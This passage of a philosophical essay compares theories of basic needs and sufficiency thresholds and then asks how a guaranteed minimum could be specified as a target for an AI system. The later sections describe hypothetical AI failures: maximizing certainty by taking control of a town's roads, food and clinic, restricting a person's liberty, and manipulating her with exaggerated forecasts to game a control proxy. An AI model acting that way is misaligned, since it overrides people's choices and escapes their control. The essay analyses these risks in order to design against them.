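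He probably overstates the importance of the three gaps in the right-hand column. Nussbaum's capabilities include the external conditions people need to use them, so a government could hardly secure bodily health without doctors or clean air. Still, a list that names a safe workplace is more useful to Ruth, because her employer or landlord might otherwise treat the dust as her own problem.

Play, relations with other species, and the part of affiliation that involves living with and for other people appear only on Nussbaum's list. Doyal and Gough have just two basic needs, health and autonomy, compared with her ten capabilities, but they also list eleven intermediate needs. More importantly, they include the intermediate needs only because these serve health or autonomy, whereas each of Nussbaum's capabilities matters in its own right.

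### Play as a test case

Doyal and Gough could accept Nussbaum's argument that women's "double day" leaves them too little time for play, and treat enough free time as a way of protecting health and autonomy. If researchers found that people in every culture become ill or unable to cope without recreation, play would qualify as an intermediate need. Their theory cannot include her other argument, that play is itself part of a worthwhile life.

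Gough gives less weight to relations with other species. He calls it "incredible" that Nussbaum ranks them with bodily integrity, and she herself acknowledged a lack of consensus about including them. He counts damage to the natural world only when it harms people's health or autonomy. A floor based on his list would therefore protect villagers from a polluted river, but it would give them no claim to a forest they love if losing it would not harm their health or autonomy.

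Starting from harm makes the dispute about play easier to settle because it becomes partly a question of evidence, whereas nobody could test whether a life without play is worthy of human dignity. But need theorists still disagree with one another. Braybrooke's list includes recreation and sexual activity, while Doyal and Gough's includes neither, although both theories start from what people cannot do without. The lists differ because Braybrooke asks what people need to fill four roles, and Doyal and Gough ask what people need to act at all. Which question to ask is also open to argument, like the meaning of dignity.

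Soper (1993), in her review *A Theory of Human Need*, describes a dilemma for anyone who lists basic needs. Few people will object to a very abstract account of needs, but it will not help anyone design a welfare policy. A more detailed account is useful, but its writer is more likely to mistake their own culture's idea of a good life for a universal need. Soper admires Doyal and Gough for facing this dilemma, though she calls their list "somewhat puritanical and limited".

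A longer list can be safer than a short one if the guarantor offers people opportunities. Someone with no interest in play can ignore the opportunity, while someone who cares about it loses a good deal if it is missing. Gough concedes that he and Doyal paid too little attention to Sen's distinction between functionings and capabilities, and that the distinction would help them answer charges of paternalism. A guarantor could take the minimum's items from their theory and still guarantee them as opportunities. This would be pointless for a few items. For example, a guarantor that brings clean water to a village has no reason to keep the polluted well open so that people can choose.

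### An optimum rather than survival

Doyal and Gough set a high minimum, although their theory is about avoiding serious harm. By serious harm they mean being unable to take part fully in life, which people who are merely alive, or only partly healthy, still suffer. They distinguish two levels. At the participation optimum, people have the health and abilities to choose what they will do within their own culture. At the critical optimum, they can also question that culture and join another.

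In practice, Doyal and Gough measure the optimum by the best results any country has achieved, which in the late 1980s they thought were Sweden's. For poorer countries they proposed a "constrained optimum", the best results achieved by any country with similar means. They chose Costa Rica as the standard for middle-income countries and Sri Lanka for poor ones.

They work backwards from health and autonomy to set the level of each intermediate need. Extra food improves a hungry person's health a great deal at first, then less, and eventually not at all. The threshold, which they call the minimum optimorum or "minopt", is the smallest amount that produces the best achievable level of health or autonomy. More than this can do harm, as with vitamins A and D. So although the aim is optimal health and autonomy, the guarantor can stop increasing each input once it reaches the threshold.

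This works well for food and housing, but Gough acknowledges problems with health care, where huge sums can buy tiny improvements. He calls the relationship between inputs and results asymptotic, meaning that results approach a limit but never reach it, so someone has to decide when a remaining improvement is too small to count. The standard is generous to Ruth, because if the best health systems routinely give people like her the cheap second course of treatment, the minimum now includes it.

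Des Gasper, a development scholar, accuses Doyal and Gough of "over-reach" because they start from the avoidance of serious harm but end up recommending something much more ambitious. Gough says the criticism is "well taken", though he thinks it applies even more to Nussbaum. He also admits that the best results achieved so far, which set the threshold, are hardly the independent standard he and Doyal sought. Even if every country were doing badly, the best of them would still set the threshold.

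### Whether harm assumes a good life

Calling something harm seems to require an idea of how a person's life ought to go. As Soper points out, Doyal and Gough recognize that their definition presupposes agreement about what a normal, flourishing and unharmed human life is like. They think such agreement exists. They say that if needs were only preferences, we would find nothing wrong with the society in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where drugs, sex and ignorance keep people content.

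A hedonist could reply that Huxley's citizens are fine. The example also fits the theory less well than it first appears to. His citizens are mostly healthy, have jobs, and know what their society expects of them, so they arguably have most of what basic agency requires. They do lack critical autonomy, and we may well agree that this makes their lives worse, but then we are relying on a judgement about good lives, as Nussbaum does when she appeals to dignity.

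Doyal and Gough's better reply is that people need agency to pursue any aim. Even a nun who wants only to obey her order's rules has to understand them and be well enough to follow them. She needs these things whether or not she shares anyone else's idea of a good life, so the argument is a good reason to put basic health and agency on the list. It is a much weaker argument for the optimum, because the nun can obey the rules without being able to question them. Ruth, similarly, needs lungs that will last until she finishes her figures, which may require less than the best medicine can offer.

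Doyal and Gough could answer that people change their aims, and nobody can know in advance which abilities they will want later. A guarantor that provides for millions of people would be wise to allow for this. But it would then be assuming that people should be able to change their minds, and the nun's order may regard that ability as a temptation. The nun might not value it for herself, though she could hardly object to an ability she is free not to use.

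## Whether securing enough is a reason to stop

Nussbaum, Doyal and Gough argue for bringing everyone up to a minimum, but none of them gives a guarantor a reason to stop there. Sufficientarians think it especially matters that each person has enough, and some of them do give a reason to stop, which is that once everyone has enough, nobody has a claim of justice to more. Their critics think that more is still better, and that stopping at "enough" gives up benefits people could have had.

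### What Frankfurt and Crisp meant by enough

Harry Frankfurt began the modern debate in 1987 by attacking the ideal of economic equality, and he restated his argument in *On Inequality* (2015). He thought that if everyone has enough money, it doesn't matter whether some people have more than others. By his explanation, which Shields quotes in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012), you have enough money if you are content with what you have, or if it would be reasonable for you to be. You may still be miserable, but you can't reasonably blame that on a lack of money.

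Someone who has enough in this sense is doing much better than scraping by, which makes Frankfurt's view more attractive than it may sound. A hungry family is in trouble because it has too little food, and would be even if all its neighbours were hungry too. A millionaire has much less than a billionaire, but there may be nothing wrong with her life. Frankfurt could still object to inequality that does harm. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026) point out in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* that his view is compatible with reducing inequality as a means to other goals.

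In 2003 Roger Crisp based a similar view on compassion. He argued that an impartial spectator's compassion would give worse-off people priority only if they were badly off in absolute terms. Knight's *Enough Is Too Much* recounts Crisp's best-known example, in which fine wine in Beverly Hills could go to either ten rich people or 10,000 super-rich people, and would bring each recipient two units of benefit. Prioritarians think that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, and on one version of their view the wine should go to the ten. Crisp found this absurd because the ten, though worse off than the others, don't need anyone's compassion.

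Crisp also wanted to stop small benefits to very well-off people from together outweighing a terrible loss to someone at the bottom. If each of those benefits counts for something, enough of them will outweigh the loss. He therefore gave people below the threshold absolute priority, so that any non-trivial benefit to them comes before every benefit to people above it.

Paula Casal's article "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007) separates two claims that Frankfurt made together. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. The negative thesis is that certain distributive demands, such as equality or priority for the worse off, no longer apply above the threshold. Nussbaum accepts the positive thesis and takes no position on the negative one.

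The negative thesis concerns only how to distribute benefits, so it is not itself a reason to stop providing them once everyone has enough. Knight notes that Frankfurt's doctrine allows other goals at that point, including maximizing total well-being. Someone who accepts the negative thesis could therefore send the wine to the 10,000 because that does more good in total. A reason to stop requires a further claim, either that benefits above the threshold are worthless or that providing them is someone else's responsibility.

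### Two people below the threshold

The positive thesis is also incomplete, because a guarantor may be unable to bring everyone up to the threshold. Frankfurt favoured increasing the number of people who have enough. Suppose that 100 units is enough, that Ada has 99 and Ben has 1, and that the guarantor can give either one unit to Ada or 98 units to Ben. If it aims only to increase the number of people who have enough, it helps Ada, since she will then have enough and Ben would fall short either way. Critics call this inverted priority, because it puts a small benefit to the better-off person before a much larger benefit to the worse-off one.

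Counting how many people have enough makes sense when falling just short is no better than falling far short. If two patients each need a full course of a drug to survive and only one course is available, it would be foolish to give them half each. But Ben's 98 units are real benefits, and it is hard to see why he should go without them.

Other rules avoid this result. A guarantor could minimise the total shortfall, reduce the largest shortfall first, or add up benefits while giving more weight to benefits for people who have less. All three rules favour Ben, but they can conflict in other cases. Suppose the guarantor can give 20 units to Cara, who has 70, or 10 units to Dev, who has 20.

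| Rule | Ada or Ben | Cara or Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Count heads | Ada | No preference, since neither would have enough |
| Add up shortfalls | Ben: the total left is 2, against 99 | Cara: the total left is 90, against 100 |
| Largest shortfall first | Ben: the largest left is 1, against 99 | Dev: the largest left is 70, against 80 |
| Weight the worse off | Ben | Dev, if a unit for him counts more than twice as much as a unit for Cara |

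Crisp gave priority to the worse off among people below the threshold, so he would have helped Ben. Inverted priority is therefore a good objection to maximizing the number of people who have enough, but not to the positive thesis in general.

The rules are harder to apply when the minimum includes several goods. Basili and colleagues measure a shortfall as the number of steps from a person's combination of capabilities to the nearest combination that counts as enough. This lets them add up shortfalls, but someone two steps short in health then counts the same as someone one step short in health and one in play. Nussbaum would reject that rate of exchange between health and play, and probably any other rate.

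### Fairness above the threshold

Casal's most persuasive example against the negative thesis, quoted at length in Timmer's *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (2021), is about a hospital. Every patient already has enough medicine, food and comfort when the hospital receives a donation that includes spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best of world cinema. The administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. This seems unfair, even though nobody lacks anything they need. Philosophers call this the indifference objection, because a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis apparently has to be indifferent to the administrators' choice.

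One reply is that we can condemn the administrators' bad behaviour without thinking that inequality is bad in itself. Robert Huseby makes this reply about discrimination. Knight answers with an imaginary world of two people, one with 999 units of advantage and the other with 1,000. The first has less only because somebody now dead discriminated against her on racial grounds. Knight thinks that if we have one unit to give away, it should clearly go to her, even though there is no longer any bad behaviour to prevent. He may well be right, but Huseby could say that she has a claim to redress because someone wronged her. That claim would not show that every inequality between people who have plenty is a problem. Knight thinks she would have a slightly stronger claim even without the discrimination. Crisp would deny this, and neither has much of an argument to offer the other.

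The hospital case is a bigger problem for a guarantor. The administrators are distributing shared goods, and they owe the patients fair treatment whether or not anyone is in need. An AI system that secured a minimum and had a lot left over would be in the same position.

Nielsen and Axelsen (2017), in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, keep the negative thesis but argue that many apparent inequalities above a threshold are really shortfalls below one. They say that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of life, and that each area has its own threshold. As Nussbaum had noticed, having enough of some things, such as votes, means having as much as everyone else. Nielsen and Axelsen argue that this is because having less than others makes your own share worth less, and they think the same of social status and freedom from discrimination.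 For food and health, a decent level is enough, however much other people have. Education and critical thinking come in between, because nobody's ability to think suffers when someone else thinks better, but whether your education gets you a suitable job depends on who else applies.

Nielsen and Axelsen add that a shortfall in one area can cause shortfalls in others. They cite the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, who found that people with lower social standing and less autonomy than their fellow citizens have worse health. He observed that life expectancy rises by a year and a half with every mile of the subway ride from central Washington to Montgomery County, Maryland. A sufficientarian can object to this inequality in status because it leaves some people without good enough health.

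This reply deals well with discrimination, but less well with the hospital case. The patients who miss the films lack nothing central, unless being passed over lowers their standing. If Nielsen and Axelsen say that it does, they can condemn the administrators, but the negative thesis then applies to very little. As Knight says of similar arguments, the reply would answer the whole objection only if every inequality above the threshold were also an insufficiency, which nobody claims.

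Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with what he calls the shift thesis, which is roughly that once people have enough, our reasons for benefiting them further change. Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, defines this change more exactly as "a discontinuity in the rate of change of the marginal weight" of those reasons. Distributive reasons, such as priority for the worse off, may disappear at that point, as Frankfurt and Crisp thought, but they may also just weaken or give way to reasons of another kind.

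This can happen when we satisfy a reason completely. Shields thinks we have a reason to secure the conditions in which people can hold their beliefs freely, and once we have secured them, that reason no longer supports doing more. It can also happen when one reason becomes stronger than another. Suppose one reason for giving someone a good has a weight of 20 for the first unit, 19 for the second, and so on, while another has a weight of 5 for every unit. The weakening reason is stronger for the first fifteen units, the two are equal at the sixteenth, and the constant reason is stronger after that. Shields takes the crossover to be a threshold.

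However, this works only if the stronger reason alone decides the matter. If both reasons favour helping the same person and we add them together, the total falls steadily from 25 to 24 to 23, and the sixteenth unit marks no threshold. Shields's account of parenting avoids the problem because the reasons conflict. A child has an interest in the best upbringing available, while her parents have an interest in bringing her up themselves. Parents are good enough to keep her if they fall short of the best alternative by no more than their own interest can justify. A government should then leave the family alone, even if it could have found her a better home.

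Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, welcomes the shift thesis because it lets egalitarians keep objecting to inequalities above the threshold, but he complains that Shields does not say what should happen there. Shields accepts this, and says that a sufficiency principle can be at most one part of a theory of justice. Nielsen objects that other considerations could now outweigh the claims of people who do not have enough. Shields agrees that they could. He doesn't believe there is any disadvantage, however tiny, whose removal always matters more than providing some other benefit.

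### The cost of putting the threshold first

Arneson, Stein and Knight press that last point much further. Arneson's essay is subtitled "'Good Enough' Is Not Good Enough". According to Timmer, he objects that a small change in what matters morally should not make a large difference to what we ought to do, so one more unit of advantage should not move someone from the front of the queue to the back.

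Arneson's alternative has no threshold. As Knight describes it, a distribution is more just the more it increases total advantage, improves the position of the worse off and reflects what people are responsible for, and we have to balance these against one another. Feeding someone who is starving still has much higher priority than Ruth's second course of treatment, because he is worse off and will gain more. But the reasons to help people weaken gradually as they become better off, and never disappear.

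Timmer replies that other theories also contain sudden drops in priority. He restates sufficientarianism as three claims. The first is that we have reasons to put benefits in some ranges before benefits in others, and that these reasons don't depend on a further goal. The second is that at least two of the ranges are on one scale, such as health. The third is that the lower a range is on the scale, the more priority it has. John Rawls accepts something like the first claim, because he puts basic liberties before equal opportunity. Under his theory, too, someone loses first claim on the government once their liberties are secure, and then has to wait.

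This is a good answer to a follower of Rawls, but it is less effective against Arneson. Timmer concedes that it does not apply to a prioritarian with a single measure of advantage, though he thinks few theories of justice are so simple. He also argues that a threshold need not mark a natural break in people's lives, since we may need one simply to say what we owe each other. That is a reasonable defence of drawing a line, but it does not settle how much priority people below the line should have.

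Knight grants for the sake of argument that there is a significant threshold at 100 units. He then compares a world in which one person has 200 and another has 99 with a world in which both have 100. If getting people to the threshold has absolute priority, the second world is better, even though one person loses 100 units so that the other can gain one. It would still be better if ten people, or ten billion, had to drop from 200 to 100 to provide that one unit.

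Crisp's exception for trivial benefits does not help much. At some point, a minuscule increase in a benefit must turn it from trivial into more important than any benefit above the threshold. Setting thresholds for capabilities does not help either. Nussbaum has ten thresholds, and if each has absolute priority, a very small shortfall in any of them can justify a very large loss.

Two of Knight's other cases are about fairness. In one, hard-working people deserve 200 units and idle people deserve 90. Giving everyone at least 100 could mean choosing a world in which the workers have 100 and the idlers 200 over one in which the workers have 200 and the idlers 99. Someone who thinks a minimum should be unconditional may accept that. Knight's final case is harder to accept. If three people could have either 200, 200 and 99 or 300, 100 and 100, absolute priority favours the second distribution,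 which gives one person a single extra unit but halves another's share and gives 100 more to someone who did not need help.

Sufficientarians might reply that Knight is letting small benefits add up again, which is what Crisp wanted to prevent. They often discuss a case where a worker is suffering electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and we can rescue him only by interrupting the World Cup final for millions of viewers. Almost everyone would rescue him. Knight answers with a proposal to replace an airport's shabbiest terminal. Ten million passengers a year would have shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but a handful of builders would probably suffer serious injuries. He thinks it is permissible to build the terminal, and that the transmitter case misleads us because we picture one particular victim.

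It is not clear that he is right. Each builder faces a small risk, while the worker is certain to go on suffering, and many people will think this difference matters in itself. But the airport case shows that nobody really gives absolute priority to keeping people out of serious harm.

Knight suggests that sufficientarians should give benefits below the threshold extra weight rather than absolute priority. The size of that weight can change which outcome ranks higher. In his comparison of 200 and 99 with 100 and 100, the first world has 199 units below the threshold and 100 above it, and the second has 200 units below it. If each unit below counts 101 times as much as a unit above, the totals are 20,199 and 20,200, so the second world still ranks higher. At any weight under 100, the first world does. A guarantor that used this method would have to justify the weight it chose, a problem that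 absolute priority at least avoids.

### Thresholds that nobody can reach

In *Nussbaum*, Stein (2009) criticizes Nussbaum's theory from a utilitarian position, which holds that scarce resources should go to whoever will benefit most from them. He reads her as giving absolute priority to people below her thresholds, and he thinks some of those people will never reach them. Her list includes a life of normal length, but some people will die young even if we devote all the world's resources to saving them. Since we can nearly always do a little more for them by paying for another doctor or research project, absolute priority would require us to keep paying. Stein quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who pointed out that there can easily be procedures that keep people barely alive, give them little satisfaction and cost enough to impoverish everyone else.

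Stein thinks Nussbaum has overlooked how common this is. She writes as if only a desperate society would be unable to get all its citizens to the thresholds, but some people die young in every country, however rich. Her remarks about what justice might require once everyone is above the thresholds therefore concern a situation that will never arise. A guarantor that gives a floor absolute priority may thus work forever on the last few people below it and never have anything left for the rest.

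Lowering the thresholds would not help unless they became absurdly low. Nussbaum also refuses to set a separate, lower threshold for people with severe disabilities, because she thinks it would let governments avoid their obligations. Stein would stop spending on someone when the cost became too high relative to the improvement, which he recognizes is a utilitarian way of limiting Nussbaum's theory.

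Stein is right that there has to be some limit, but it does not have to be a utilitarian one. Doyal and Gough took the best results that any country has achieved as their standard, and a guarantor could similarly promise very sick people whatever treatment the best health systems give such patients. Stein objects that such thresholds concern spending rather than capabilities. That is true, but it seems a minor drawback when the guarantor can keep the promise.

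### When the floor is cheap

Knight's examples against absolute priority all involve a choice between helping people below the threshold and helping those above it. If resources were abundant, a guarantor would rarely have to choose. It could raise the person with 99 units to 100 while the other person kept her 200, and utilitarians, prioritarians and sufficientarians would all approve. Absolute priority would then do little harm, except in Stein's cases, where a guarantor could spend any amount of wealth on ever smaller chances of a cure.

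Abundance also removes one of the best reasons for stopping once people have enough. A hospital that is short of money is right to refuse Ruth a second course of treatment while other patients are waiting for their first. Once nobody is waiting, the only reason left to refuse her is that her lungs are already good enough, and that is a weak reason. The more the guarantor could do, the more people lose when it stops. If it could secure the whole floor with a hundredth of what it can produce, and then did nothing else, people would go without 99 per cent of the benefits they might have had.

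Basili and colleagues note that everyone can have enough without abundance, though abundance would make this very easy. So the question of what to do with a surplus could arise quite early, when there is enough for everyone but people still disagree a lot about who should get the rest.

A guarantor could respond by raising the thresholds as it became more capable. Basili and his colleagues find a precedent in Karl Marx's slogan "to each according to their needs". They think Marx had a highly productive society in mind, and that by needs he meant whatever people require to flourish, which is much more than an escape from poverty. Nussbaum's thresholds also rise over time. But if the thresholds rose every time the guarantor could do more, no level would ever count as enough, and the guaranteed minimum would become a quantity to maximize.

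### Worthless, or not the guarantor's business

Saying that a guarantor should stop at enough could mean two different things. The first is that benefits above the threshold have no value. Nielsen has explored a view like this, on which the threshold is the point where people cannot become any better off in the ways that matter to justice. This is plausible for some goods. Timmer observes that once someone is free from deprivation, calling them extremely free from it adds nothing. But this shows only that their deprivation is over. The second course would still improve Ruth's lungs, and she would be glad of it.

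Alternatively, they might mean that benefits above the threshold are valuable but are not the guarantor's responsibility. A fire brigade, for example, is responsible for putting out a fire but not for redecorating the house afterwards, even though redecorating it would be worthwhile. Similarly, in Shields's case of good enough parents, the government leaves the child with them while knowing that she could have had a better upbringing.

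Most of the objections in this debate are to the claim that benefits above the threshold do not matter, or that their distribution does not. Someone who thinks only that the guarantor should not pursue those benefits on its own initiative can agree with Arneson that more is better at every level, and with Knight about the victim of discrimination. They still need a reason for restricting this particular agent. One reason is that people above the threshold want different things, so a guarantor that kept going would have to choose between their health, work and friendships using its own weights, as the maximizing system did with Ruth.

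A floor for an AI system requires nothing stronger than this. Its designers have to decide what the system should do, but they don't need a complete theory of what is good or just. They also don't have to give the floor absolute priority. They could tell the system to treat shortfalls as very important without letting it halve one person's advantages to give someone below the floor a single unit.

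But a guarantor can more easily say that something is not its business when somebody else can do it. A fire brigade can leave the decorating to the owner because she can buy paint. If an AI system controlled most of what a society produces and stopped once it had secured the floor, there might be nobody else who could provide Ruth's second course. The system would have to let people use the surplus for their own purposes, so someone would have to divide it between them, and Casal's hospital example shows the danger of doing that arbitrarily. As Shields admits, sufficientarians need another principle to say what a fair division would be. However a fair share is worked out, Ruth could use hers to order the second course herself, and the guarantor would not have to judge whether better lungs are worth having.

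## How a guaranteed minimum can be written as a target for AI

Telling an AI system to make sure that everyone has enough leaves open whether it may take away some of a person's options if she still has enough without them, and how certain it must be that she will go on having enough. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the ideas of Sen and Nussbaum into a formal model that gives a fairly exact answer to the first question. The model leaves out uncertainty, and uncertainty is where a guaranteed minimum can most easily turn back into a maximization target.

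### From resources to possible lives

Imagine a mountaineer called Tove, who lives in a small valley town. The model describes her situation with these symbols:

| Symbol | What it stands for | In Tove's case |
|---|---|---|
| x | A bundle of resources, including information | Savings, ropes, weather reports |
| X | Every bundle she could get hold of | What she could have if she sold her van |
| c | Personal characteristics that let her turn resources into functionings | Strong legs, knowing how to read a map |
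| s | Relevant conditions in her society | A mountain rescue service, clubs that admit women |
| f | A way of using the resources | Guiding tourists with the ropes |
| b | The resulting combination of functionings | A year of guiding, with good health and company |
| Q | Every combination she could achieve | All the lives open to her |
| θ | The thresholds, one for each basic capability | Enough health, enough affiliation |
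| Q* | The combinations in Q that meet every threshold | The lives in which she has enough of both |

London and Heidari write b = f(x; s, c), where b is what Tove ends up doing and being, x is her resources, f is how she uses them, s is her society and c is her personal characteristics. At any given moment she can choose x and f but cannot change s or c. If her legs weaken as she grows old, she can do less with the same resources. Q contains every b she could reach through her choice of x and f.

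To get from Q to Q*, the model scores each combination on the basic capabilities. Nussbaum's list would give ten scores and ten thresholds. A combination belongs to Q* only if every score meets its threshold, so, as Nussbaum requires, a high score on one capability cannot make up for a shortfall on another.

Suppose there are only two goods, health and affiliation, each scored from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 50. Tove has four ways to spend the year. The numbers are invented.

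| Way of spending the year | Health | Affiliation | In Q*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office job in town | 80 | 60 | Yes |
| Guiding on marked routes | 60 | 70 | Yes |
| Looking after a remote hut | 75 | 20 | No |
| Winter climbing with friends | 30 | 85 | No |

If the office job and the guiding disappeared, Tove could still be healthy at the hut or have good company on the winter climbs, but she could not have both, so Q* would be empty. Someone who checked each threshold separately would miss this, because Tove could still reach each one.

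The thresholds in the model are the same in every society, rich or poor, but they vary with c because some people with profound disabilities could never reach certain levels. Nussbaum rejects such exceptions.

London and Heidari do not say how high the thresholds should be, and Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, complain that Nussbaum's own level is also unclear. Ratti and Graves use her list to audit medical AI tools. An auditor can often work without a specific threshold, because it is enough to find out whether a tool expands or restricts what patients can do, but a guarantor needs one to know when it has provided the minimum.

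### What the model forbids

London and Heidari derive two conditions that any morally permissible interaction must meet. An interaction is any way that another person or an AI system changes someone's available resources, characteristics or social conditions. It includes the effect of hiring software on an applicant who doesn't know the software exists.

Under Condition 1, an interaction must not empty Q*. If at least one life open to Tove meets every threshold beforehand, at least one must do so afterwards. A system that ended her guiding would meet this condition, because the office job would remain. London and Heidari call the condition "relatively weak" and explain that Q* represents a social minimum. People may reasonably give up part of it for something they want more.

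Condition 2 protects the person's own life plan. It uses a function v that scores each combination by how well it serves her considered goals. Suppose Tove wants to climb hard routes and to earn enough to support her mother. Winter climbing gives her the hardest routes, the office job gives her the most money, and guiding gives her a fair amount of both. Switching from any of these lives to another would help one goal and hurt the other, so the model calls all three maximal. The hut pays badly and involves little climbing, so it is not maximal. After an interaction, for each of the three maximal lives, Tove must still have an available life that is at least as good on both goals.

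A system that ended her guiding would therefore break Condition 2 unless it offered her something as good. Ending the winter climbs would also break Condition 2, even though they lie outside Q*. London and Heidari accept that a society may sometimes forbid extremely dangerous climbing, but only on strict terms.

Condition 2 is much harder to apply than Condition 1, which requires only information about which lives Tove could lead and how they score on a list that is the same for everyone. For Condition 2, the system would have to identify her considered goals and distinguish them from passing desires, and London and Heidari expect mistakes about this to be common. Condition 2 is also too strict. If Tove and a rival both want the town's only post as head guide, an AI system that helps the employer choose the rival removes one of the best lives open to Tove but hardly wrongs her.

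Neither condition requires an AI system to guarantee anyone the minimum. Condition 1 applies to people who already have a life above the thresholds. If Q* is empty, London and Heidari say that the minimal obligation is to avoid worsening the person's access to basic capabilities. A system that did nothing to help a starving man would violate neither condition. They hold that everyone is entitled to a non-empty Q* and that it is a moral shortcoming when people are forced to live below the minimum, but neither condition makes anyone responsible for correcting this.

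They treat raising someone above a threshold as assistance, which is admirable but not required, and they say that the most significant benefits are of this kind. But their formula for assistance leaves out the people who need it most. It requires some life in the new Q* to be better than some life in the old one, so if the old Q* was empty, a rescue does not count. This is surely a slip, and counting any change from an empty Q* to a non-empty one would fix it. For the AI to be a guarantor, that kind of help would also have to be a duty.

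London and Heidari want to give AI developers and ethicists a shared vocabulary. They warn against coding their conditions into a system and automating compliance, because they foresee serious ethical and technical difficulties. One difficulty is that the model covers a single moment and assumes each choice has a known result. In practice, results are uncertain, since an office may close or a guide may break her leg despite being careful.

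### Three instructions for one mountaineer

Suppose Tove has chosen to spend the year guiding, with a few winter climbs. An AI system can leave her alone or take some of the steps below, each adding to the ones before it.

| What the system does | Her chance of staying above both thresholds all year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| Gives her a rescue beacon and better forecasts | 96% |
| Has the winter routes closed | 98% |
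| Moves her into the office job and monitors her health | 99.5% |
| Takes control of the town's roads, food supply and clinic | 99.9% |

A system instructed to keep an above-threshold option open makes sure that Tove could live as a guide or an office worker. It has no reason to close the winter routes. It may offer her the beacon, but the instruction doesn't require it to.

If the AI is instructed to maximize the probability that she stays above both thresholds, it chooses the bottom row of the table and then looks for ways to raise the probability further. The gains shrink from six percentage points to less than half a point, but they never reach zero, and the instruction includes no penalty for pursuing them. Although health and affiliation still have thresholds, the AI is now maximizing certainty, which has none. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a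 similar problem with a factory AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. It can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it always has a reason to make more.

Adding liberty to the list would help, but it would not solve the problem. Nussbaum's list includes practical reason and control over one's environment, and a system that ran the whole town would surely push Tove below those thresholds. Even with these thresholds in the target, the system could restrict her until she was just above them, and it would have a reason to do so whenever this made her health a little safer. It would also have a new reason to control anybody who might one day threaten her liberty.

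Defining the floor in terms of opportunities does not remove the problem either. A system told to maximize the probability that Tove always has an above-threshold option would leave her free to climb, but it might take over the local economy to protect the office job from a recession. Condition 1 avoids this problem because it limits only what the system does to Tove, so the system can comply by leaving her alone. A guarantor cannot comply that way, because it has to ensure a result that other people and bad luck also affect.

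### Enough certainty

The remaining instruction is to meet a stated reliability, say 95 per cent, and then stop. This works well in Tove's case, because the beacon takes her to 96 per cent and the system has no reason to do more.

However, every step below the beacon in the table would also meet the target, so the instruction allows the system to stop at the beacon but doesn't require it to. Stuart Armstrong raised this problem in a 2011 LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. An agent that accepts any plan above some level will also accept one far above it, and turning itself into a maximizer may be an easy way to make sure it reaches that level. Bostrom likewise pointed out that the most natural way for an AI to find a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success might be to work out the plan with the highest chance.

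One remedy is to ask for the least controlling plan that reaches 95 per cent. This picks out the beacon, as long as somebody can measure control. If the measure counts only closed roads and locked doors, a system might frighten Tove with exaggerated forecasts instead. It would then be minimizing a proxy for control, and Gabriel's warning about proxies that are almost right applies to minimizing as much as to maximizing.

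Jessica Taylor suggested a different remedy in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts with the actions that a trusted source, such as a competent official, might take. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from, for example, the top tenth. No action is then more than ten times as likely as it would be from the official. If officials hardly ever seize control of a town's food supply, the system will hardly ever do so either. This protection depends on how safely the official would act, and it weakens when the system makes very many choices.

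The designer also has to choose the reliability level with care, because small yearly risks accumulate. If Tove has a 99 per cent chance of staying above the thresholds each year, and each year's risk is independent, her chance of staying above them for fifty years is only about 60 per cent. A designer who finds that too low may ask for 99 per cent over the whole fifty years, which requires the system to achieve about 99.98 per cent each year.

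If each of a million people has a 99 per cent chance of staying above a threshold for a year, about 10,000 of them will probably fall below it, which seems too many for a guarantee. If the instruction instead demands a 99 per cent chance that nobody falls below, and people's risks are independent, the system has to reduce each person's risk to about one in a hundred million. Even a modest threshold would then require almost as much control as maximizing. Stein's point that some people will die young whatever anyone spends on them suggests that no system could meet this demand.

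A stated level of reliability can give a guarantor a stopping point, provided that it applies to each person separately, covers a definite period, and comes with limits on the means the guarantor may use. If the system must also become ever more confident that it has reached 95 per cent, Bostrom's factory problem arises again. The instruction has to let the system rely on its best estimate after a reasonable amount of checking, even though the estimate will sometimes be wrong.

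### Thresholds in working systems and simulations

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) tests thresholds in real language models, on a much smaller problem. Its method, SITAlign, changes how a trained model chooses its words without retraining it. SITAlign makes replies as helpful as possible, provided their expected harmlessness reaches a threshold. At each step, it takes ten likely continuations, estimates how helpful and how harmless the finished reply would be after each one, and makes the better ones more likely. It gives harmlessness extra weight only when expected harmlessness would otherwise fall below the threshold.

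To find a sensible threshold, the researchers had a small model write replies to risky prompts and scored them for harmlessness from −36 to 0. The language model GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of replies scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so they argued that there was little need to maximize the score. They then compared SITAlign with a rival that maximizes a weighted mixture of goals. GPT-4 rated SITAlign's replies at least as helpful as a baseline model's more often than it did the rival's, by a margin of 22.3 per cent. The margin was about 10 per cent when the threshold was for humour. The rival scored higher on the goals for which SITAlign had only a threshold, as one would expect. GPT-4 both helped to justify the threshold and judged the results, so human judges might have seen less of a difference.

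The experiment shows that setting a threshold for one goal can allow better results on another, but SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, so it doesn't show that a system can stop maximizing altogether. Its thresholds also apply only to expected scores, which can hide a shortfall just as a high national average can. A guarantor would need a separate condition for each person, such as a 95 per cent chance of scoring at least 50.

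Combining several goods into one score causes similar trouble, even when the formula seems to protect each good. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes measuring how automation affects a society by multiplying scores for agency, well-being and economic stability. Multiplication is meant to ensure that all three are adequate, because a zero for any of them makes the total zero. But if none is zero, a high score on one can still make up for a low score on another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.243, which is higher than the 0.216 from scoring 0.6 on all three.

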